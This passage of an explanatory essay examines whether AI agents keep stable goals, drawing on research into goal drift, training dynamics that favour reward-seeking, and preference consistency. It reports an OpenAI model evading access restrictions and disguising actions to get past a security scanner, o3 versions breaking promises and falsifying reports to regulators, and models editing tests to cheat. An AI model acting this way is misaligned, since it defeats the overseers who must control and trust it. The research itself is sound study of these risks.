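McClennen used the cost of such devices to argue for resolve. A bookkeeper who would otherwise buy the commitment studies for the qualification either way, and resolve saves her the fee, which is better by both standards. But by the kitchen standard, never starting is better still. Resolve and commitment devices both favour the standard the agent was using when it made the plan. If the bookkeeper had first thought about the qualification in her kitchen, she would not have planned to study for it.

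The size of the deposit matters too. Any deposit above 1 is enough to keep her revising. If it is below 3, she will also stop when she should. Once the job has disappeared, revising would leave her 3 worse off, so she would rather lose the deposit. With a deposit of 5, she would revise for a worthless exam.

A commitment also fails if she can undo it cheaply. In the kitchen she would pay up to 1 to get out of the arrangement with her deposit intact. If the firm sold releases for 0.5, she would buy one and finish at −4.5, counting the fee, the course and the release, which is worse than if she had never used the firm.

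### Notes, instructions and supervisors

An AI agent built on a language model works by producing text, some of which operates tools such as a web browser or a file editor. It remembers a task mostly through the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. On long tasks, agents often also write notes to a file and read them later.

A written plan guides an agent only if the agent tends to follow it. A note that lists tonight's chapters will get the bookkeeper through her revision if she follows her notes, but it won't help her if the textbook is missing. If the note also includes her reason for studying, she can find another way to prepare. She can also judge that reason by her kitchen standard and decide to stop. Any mistake in the notes will affect everyone who relies on them later.

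Developers usually give an agent its goal in a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. During the task, the goal works much like a constant objective, but the next prompt can replace it with the opposite goal. The prompt and the model's training to follow instructions together keep the agent on course. This can fail if the prompt is ambiguous or conflicts with something else the agent reads during the task.

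A supervisor can also keep track of the project's objective and check the work in short pieces, as in Greenblatt's proposal for hourly review. But some work is hard to divide. In a large debugging job, each repair may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A supervisor who checks steps one at a time can approve every step and still end up with a result nobody would have approved.

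### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its researchers estimate how long skilled professionals need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

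METR's original measurements showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

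The longer an agent's horizon, the less often it can be abandoning its goal. An agent that completes half of its 16-hour tasks can't be abandoning its goal for good at an average rate above about 4.2% per hour of human work, because at that rate half of its attempts would fail for this reason alone. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the limit is 50%.

The true rate is probably much lower, because agents also fail when they lack the necessary skill. METR looked at tasks near the two-hour horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had mostly failed by losing track of the task at random, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

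The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

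Agents do less well when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR's standard tasks have clear goals, and nobody tries to talk the agent out of them. They show how well an agent keeps going when the work is difficult, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when something in its surroundings favours a different goal.

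### Pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents under that kind of pressure by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each available stock served one goal or the other. Each quarter the agent received new prices and money to invest. It also received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, although none directly instructed it to switch.

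The researchers defined goal drift as a departure from the assigned goal and measured it by comparing the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without the pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

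The stronger prompt was less effective when the agent first had to pursue a different goal. In this version, the agent had to seek profit so that it could cut emissions later, notice when it had made enough, and switch back. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text. In 240 runs it always invested new money as its goal required, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

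The agents mostly drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with filler of the same length, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the drift. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of behaviour in their context, but most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant. Values learned in training may also have contributed, since messages that appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty had more influence than blunt demands.

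### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba released in 2025. Under the original pressure, these newer models showed no drift over 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted away from profit. A newer model took over for another ten quarters and could see the whole record. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been steady when working alone, generally drifted further. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted better, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. GPT-5-mini did so only when explicitly told in the prompt that stocks the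 fund already held counted toward the requirement to use the whole budget.

In another version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters reducing emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more when it should have gone back to pursuing profit. Most of the models that took over correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten quarters.

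Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Profit was the goal these two had been given at the start, though someone who saw only the second part of the run might think it was a firm objective of their own. Qwen3-235B also went along with another agent's drift. A tendency to continue whatever the record contains would explain both results.

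How well a model keeps its goal also depends on the kind of work. The researchers built a hospital simulation in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini in this simulation, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The hospital task was simpler, which may explain the difference. Each test used only five or ten runs per model, and the agents always chose between just two goals. Even so, the results suggest a risk in shared notes and records, because a later agent may treat an earlier agent's mistakes as part of the plan.

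### Persistence in a long-running model

An agent can also be too persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When this model met a restriction on what it could access, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

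In one case, a user asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions instead and spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the internet. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and openly described this as a way to get past the scanner.

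These incidents fit Soares's claim that agents good at long tasks will treat restrictions as obstacles. But the benchmark case also shows that an agent can be persistent without staying loyal to its assigned goal. The model worked hard to carry out an instruction it had found during the task, and in doing so broke one from its user.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Its researchers had found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and they trained this model to remember them, which kept it within its instructions for longer. They also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.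 OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The model's good behaviour on long tasks therefore depends partly on a monitor and a user who can stop it.

### The same model under different goals

Agents that finish tasks that would take a person a day or more of work can evidently keep to an assigned goal through many steps and setbacks. This supports the planning argument within a single plan, but it doesn't show that the agent will pursue the same goal in its next task. METR's researchers start every attempt as a separate run, and the same model may look for a security flaw in one run and train a small neural network in another. In the trading simulation, the same models maximised profit under one prompt and cut emissions under another.

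The success of these agents could also come from a motive that lasts from task to task. A model whose only goal was to get a high score from whoever grades its work would pursue profit or low emissions, whichever the grader wanted. It would complete as many long tasks as a model that adopts each goal it receives. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which doing the task and getting a high score require different actions.

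## How training can favour motives that apply in every context

A model that wants a high score can act on that motive in every task it trains on, whereas skill at balancing portfolios helps only with portfolios. Some writers on AI safety argue that training will therefore favour general motives. If so, an agent could acquire something close to a global objective without losing money to inconsistent exchange rates.

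### Why a fixed goal should sit above everything else

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned an assumption held by many AI safety researchers, that an advanced AI would have one fixed goal as the outermost layer of its mind, which determines which of its abilities it uses and when. Nostalgebraist called such a system a wrapper-mind and asked why anyone should expect one. A system can be very good at achieving many smaller aims without having an unchanging aim above them. People, for example, are capable in many fields but sometimes reconsider even their deepest aims.

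Thane Ruthenis, whose *Value Formation* describes rules of thumb developing into an optimiser, answered that the cause is greedy optimisation. At each step, training makes the small change that most improves the score, regardless of what the system valued before. Rules of thumb are enough in familiar situations, but unfamiliar ones require a way to invent new rules, and that process needs a target. Any target other than the one implicit in the rewards will sometimes produce rules that score badly, so training keeps pushing the target towards the implicit one. Ruthenis expects the rewards in a realistic training programme to imply several distinct goals, as they seem to in humans, rather than a single neat formula.

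This argument explains why training might improve a system's aims, but it assumes that training continues until no better aim is within reach. The maze-solving network's training stopped well short of that, because a mixture of tendencies was enough to do well. Greedy optimisation also has little effect on aims that make no difference to the score. If two local rules already get the maximum score in their own tasks, replacing them with one goal would not improve it.

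In Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, the pressure towards broader values comes from within the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper refuses Saturday work, leaves the office by five and never takes calls at dinner. She might come to see these rules as special cases of one value, time with her children. The new value is simpler and covers situations that the old rules didn't mention. But it may conflict with them, for instance when her children are away and working on Saturday wouldn't take any time from them. Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between making an agent's values simpler and preserving its existing ones.

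Ngo calls the opposite process value concretization, in which a broad value gives rise to more specific ones. The bookkeeper might take her children swimming every week because she cares about them, and later come to value the trip itself, even once the children would rather do something else. An agent could therefore gain a general value and a new set of local ones at the same time. Ngo describes both processes but gives no way to calculate which will have the stronger effect.

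### A competition between a general motive and local methods

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, presents a simple calculation in *Physics of RL* (2026). It models reinforcement learning on many environments, each a type of task with its own rewards, and divides a system's attempts at a task into two groups. In reward-seeking attempts, the system reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. In the rest, it uses methods suited to that environment without thinking about reward.

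Let p be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, s the average reward they earn, and ℓ the average reward of the local methods. In environment i, the expected reward is

Rᵢ = pᵢsᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)ℓᵢ

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. It is convenient to track their log-odds, such as log(p/(1 − p)), which can rise or fall without limit. If training moves each of these in the direction that raises expected reward, they change at the following rates:

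- Log-odds of pᵢ: Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(sⱼ − ℓⱼ)
- Log-odds of sᵢ: a · Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ · pⱼ · sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)
- Log-odds of ℓᵢ: b · Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ · (1 − pⱼ) · ℓⱼ(1 − ℓⱼ)

In the first line, reward-seeking becomes more common where it earns more than the local methods do. Meinke calls the difference s − ℓ the skill gap. The other two lines describe how the system improves at each approach with practice, in proportion to how often it uses that approach. a and b set how fast it learns. C, S and L measure transfer, meaning how much a change in environment j carries over to environment i.

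In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local methods in two ways. It may start with a higher reward and stay ahead because the local methods improve slowly, or it may start with the same reward and improve quickly enough to pull ahead. Otherwise the local methods catch up before the general motive has spread, and the system then gains little from thinking about reward.

Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than local methods do. Suppose all N environments are alike. Reward-seeking always earns the full reward of 1, and the local methods start at 0.5 and learn at speed b = 1. Reward-seeking transfers completely, while local methods don't transfer at all. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, the log-odds of reward-seeking initially rise at a rate of N × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.005N. The log-odds of local success rise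 at 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Local learning is therefore about fifty times faster when there is one environment, and the two rates are equal when there are 50.

In this version, dividing the first equation by the third gives an exact relation between the starting and final values:

h(p_end) − h(p_start) = N × [h(ℓ_end) − h(ℓ_start)], where h(u) = log(u/(1 − u)) − 1/u

If training stops when the expected reward reaches 0.99, the final share of reward-seeking attempts is:

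| Environments | Starting share of 1% | Starting share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 98% | 42% |

A motive that is ten times rarer at the start needs about ten times as many environments to do equally well. Meinke found a similar pattern in a more general version of the model, where reward-seeking needs more environments to take over when its starting share is smaller. Plotted with both quantities on logarithmic scales, this relationship is close to a straight line. It stayed roughly straight in simulations where up to 10,000 environments differed in their starting conditions, learning speeds and similarity to one another.

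Meinke warns against taking the model's details seriously. In it, every attempt falls into one of two groups, and getting better at a task by local methods doesn't help a system that is also thinking about reward. In practice, someone who studies the examiner's habits still benefits from knowing the subject. Meinke suspects that including this benefit would make reward-seeking easier to learn. To test the model, he proposes training small language models on sets of environments, measuring the skill gaps and transfer directly, and checking whether the model predicts the outcome.

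### The Price equation

Biologists face a similar problem when they ask why a trait spreads through a population. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the same equation applies to a language model during training. The population is all the answers the model might give, and the answers it is more likely to give are more common in that population.

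Let q be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as whether it mentions the grader, the program or person that scores the model's work. Let T be the average of q over all the model's answers, and let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, q) + E[ω · Δq]

The first term, called selection, is the covariance between ω and q. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, two of which mention the grader. After a training step, those two have probabilities of 35% and 25%, and the other two have 20% each. The values of ω are then 1.4, 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and the probability of an answer that mentions the grader rises from 50% to 60%.

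The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait of a given answer. It is zero for any trait visible in the answer's text, such as whether it mentions the grader, because the same text has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for traits inside the network, since training may change how the network represents a concept.

Through the selection term, a trait can spread even if the rewards don't depend on it. If good answers happen to mention the grader, mentions of the grader will spread. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first demonstrated it in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with answer quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

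They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure reliance on hints, they showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and checked whether its answers followed the hint. After 100 training steps, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

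Following a hint works on any question, so it resembles the general motive in Meinke's model. It spread because it often led to the right answer and was apparently easier for the model being trained than arithmetic. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change, but calculating them requires the model's probabilities both before and after each training step. The equation therefore explains how a trait has spread, but forecasting its spread also requires a theory of which answers training will favour.

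Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) works towards such a theory. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks the change in how often a trait appears into separate training pressures and quantifies each. Researchers can then compare explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

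Measurements like these could help separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. In the simple run above, 50 environments also mean 50 times as much training, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. But Meinke's model gives reason to expect an effect from variety alone. If the same amount of training covers more environments, the system gets less practice in each, so its local methods stay weak for longer, while a motive that transfers still gains from every attempt.

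### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

These theories predict that a general motive can spread, but such a motive is hard to observe because seeking reward and doing what developers intended usually lead to the same behaviour. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which motive it is acting on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and it may recognise a crude trap like this as a test.

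Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched whether their behaviour followed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and another party preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is

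rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate of the style when the other party likes it

The result is positive if the model sides with the grader. Giving the other party the opposite preference is essential, because a model given only the grader's preferences may infer that users want the same. Models did make such inferences in early experiments with documents about only one party.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capability, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

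A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
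|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the second condition, whereas a model that followed its leadership would have broken it more often. The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

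They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, both of which had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had evidently learned something broader than that one way of cheating. This fits other evidence that narrow training can change behaviour widely.

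The results for o3 support the idea that training spread a general motive, but they don't show that it applied equally everywhere. Siding with the grader rose clearly on the short programming problems and the promise task. The rise was smaller, and the evidence mixed, on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises. The models may have sought reward less in those settings, or they may have failed to recall the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks, so a model might seek reward when programming and rely on other habits in conversation.

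The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt did not reproduce the increase in reward-seeking.

That result counts against the view that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward, but it doesn't explain why Olmo differed. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow for the motive to develop. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to make their invented documents work. They had warned that if the documents had no effect on a new model, either the model wasn't seeking reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs in a usable way. For a convincing comparison, researchers would first need to show that the method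 can detect reward-seeking in a copy of Olmo trained to seek reward.

### When local motives win

Meinke's model can also show when variety in training fails to produce a general motive. In the simple version with 50 environments and a starting share of 1%, reward-seeking ended up in 95% of attempts. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Final share of reward-seeking |
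|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Local methods improve ten times faster | 1.4% |
| The habit of reward-seeking doesn't transfer | 1.1% |
| Local methods transfer completely too | 1.1% |
| Reasoning about reward costs 0.2 per attempt | 0.1% |

Fast local learning closes the skill gap before reward-seeking can spread. Without transfer between environments, each one is a separate competition, and adding more makes no difference. If local methods transfer as well as the general motive does, a variety of environments helps both equally. In the last case, reward-seeking earns only 0.8 net. Its share peaks at 1.7% and falls once the local methods earn more than 0.8.

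The cost might be a penalty for long reasoning, which developers sometimes impose to make systems cheaper to run. A commenter on *Physics of RL* thought that costs belong in the model but could favour either local skills or a general motive. If a system needs local skill to earn reward anyway, thinking about the grader is extra effort that training should remove. But learning a separate skill for every environment also takes effort, and one motive that works everywhere might achieve the same performance with less.

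In an extreme case, a system could earn full reward by memorising the right action for every situation in training, without any general motive. More plausibly, it could learn different motives for different kinds of task, as shard theory expects. Another commenter suggested that such motives might make good strategies easier to find. For instance, a programmer who likes tidy code may notice a useful simplification that someone thinking only about passing an exam would miss.

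A motive can also be general without having anything to do with reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is one of a family of simple motives that would do equally well in training. The paper considers it far from certain that training will produce any of them, partly because developers can make better motives score almost as highly. One way to do this is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the grader. A model that does so is then following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a desire to please the grader.

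In *Puria's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Puria warns that this might not work as intended. Training could strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to particular features of the environment, which would hide the motive instead of removing it. Puria also suggests that models' habit of following automated graders to the letter may be partly confined to work they think a program will grade. If developers removed models' general knowledge of how grading works, models might find it harder to tell such work from work for a person, and the habit could spread to work for people. Puria considers this possible but not the most likely outcome. It illustrates how context-bound behaviour can depend on an agent's ability to recognise its context.

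### The same motive outside training

Even a motive that applies in every training environment may not be a stable goal elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that, much like the maze-solving network, learned to run to the right because the coin that earned its reward was always at that end of the game level. During training, the agent seemed to want only coins, and a level with the coin somewhere else was needed to distinguish that motive from running to the right.

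Such differences can be hard to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped determine how the agents behaved in these environments. An agent's reward history is therefore not enough to identify its goal, because two features can earn the same reward in training even when one is much easier to notice.

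Reward-seeking has a similar gap, because a model may meet situations with no grader, where its motive has no clear target. Two models that sought reward equally well in training could pursue different goals in those situations. A third possibility is that the shared motive is not a goal in the ordinary sense. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), count anything that helps predict a system's decisions as a motivation, including a tendency to close every bracket it opens. A programming model could carry that tendency into every project, and we could not infer from it which projects the model wanted to succeed.

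## How consistent language models are across contexts

Training might give a model one motive for every task or a different motive for each, and theory alone doesn't settle which. Researchers have put well over a million choices to language models to see whether the answers follow a single standard. Their results can seem to conflict because they measure three different things:

- Consistency within a format: whether one utility function fits a model's answers when every question has the same form.
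- Consistency across contexts: whether the answers stay the same when the wording, the setting or the task changes.
- Randomness: how much the answers vary when researchers repeat exactly the same question.

Suppose a model compares three job candidates. When it reads their records as a table, it always picks Ann over Bo, Bo over Cy and Ann over Cy. When it reads the same records as prose, it always makes the opposite choices. The model is perfectly consistent within each format, but its ranking reverses when the format changes. A researcher who pooled all the answers would find that each candidate won half the time, and might conclude that the model was indifferent.

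### An early test with budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether any single utility function could explain the choices of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 decisions, the model split 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from one decision to the next. If more of each good is always better, no utility function can explain a buyer who chooses basket X when basket Y is cheaper and later chooses Y when X is cheaper.

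Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the decisions contain no such contradictions. A score of 0.9 means the contradictions disappear if a basket counts as rejected only when it cost at most 90% as much as the chosen basket. GPT averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 on choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing money with a stranger, and food. People who faced the same decisions averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Increasing the randomness of GPT's output hardly changed its scores, although it made almost a tenth of the answers unusable.

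Rewording the prices had a much larger effect. When the instructions gave the number of points per unit instead of the number of units per point, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When GPT had to pick from 11 ready-made baskets, they fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also dropped, but by less.

Unlike the bookkeeper, who has an orderly exchange rate in each room, GPT made orderly choices in the original format but often made choices in the others that fitted no utility function. With the reworded prices, it still tended to buy less of a food when its price rose, though less reliably than before. It hardly responded to price in choices about risk and delayed payments, and when sharing money it tended to buy slightly more of whatever had become more expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT fell back on common phrases such as "equal split" when the format was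 unfamiliar, but they did not test this.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Later studies tested whether larger models had more orderly preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the events in both orders, and pooled the answers.

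They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If the averages differ by 2, the figure rises to 98%. The fit therefore treats an occasional contrary answer as noise, and it predicts where such answers should be most common.

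Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately, and larger models had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

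These results mainly concern consistency within a single format. A drawback of pooling the two orders is that a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between the options in every pair. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the fits held up under translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. However, none of these changes gave the model a different task.

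The trend with capability also appears when models have to do the tasks they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way and found that the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. The researchers also found shared preferences across models for technical work over real estate and for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice.

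### Exchange rates and the option to be neutral

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

An exchange rate from this curve can be large even when the preference behind it is weak. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. Saving ten Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because 0.1 × ln(10) is 0.23. But if each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The ten-to-one rate would come mostly from the small weight the model gives to the number of people saved.

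In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether the preference exists outside forced choices. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. When they removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries appeared. They concluded that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask.

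The two findings are compatible if GPT-4o has a weak leaning that appears only when it has to choose. It may also have learned to say that all lives are equal, in which case its neutral answers would reflect a rule about what to say rather than a lack of preference. Either way, an exchange rate from forced choices is a poor guide to what the model would do when it can decline to choose.

Khan and colleagues found similar shifts in a less direct test, in which five models rated job application letters written to express different cultural values. Telling the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed how they rated long-term against short-term thinking, but did not clearly change how they rated attitudes to hierarchy. Khan and colleagues kept randomness as low as the models' settings allowed, so it is unlikely to explain these differences. Their experiments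 therefore mostly test consistency across contexts.

### What survives a change of task

In the fullest comparison of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues gave five models writing tasks and found that exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. They used the same kind of fit as *Utility Engineering*, with 50 outcomes. The overall order of the outcomes barely changed, and the average agreement between contexts was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. The models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, whatever they were writing.

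Most of the change across contexts was in closer comparisons. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, most often outcomes about animals, human lives and the AI itself. The typical amount of money that a model treated as equal to a life varied by a factor of 1.89. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

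The researchers also measured how much incidental changes affect one model's rankings of countries. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the amount of randomness. They made no such comparison for exchange rates. The 2.47 figure is the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest across five contexts, so some of it could be sampling error. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

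More capable models were not more consistent across tasks. Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. Five models from different developers cannot establish a trend, but this is a reason not to read too much into the scaling result from *Utility Engineering*. A model can become more coherent within a format while also becoming more sensitive to context. A more capable model may be better at identifying what kind of text it is writing.

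Some models seem much more consistent than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models chose a long-term benefit over a short-term one under eight descriptions of the situation, such as deciding as the head of a household. The share of long-term choices varied across descriptions by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others. Changing the labels of the options had almost no effect on most models, at least for the time horizons where the choice was clearest.

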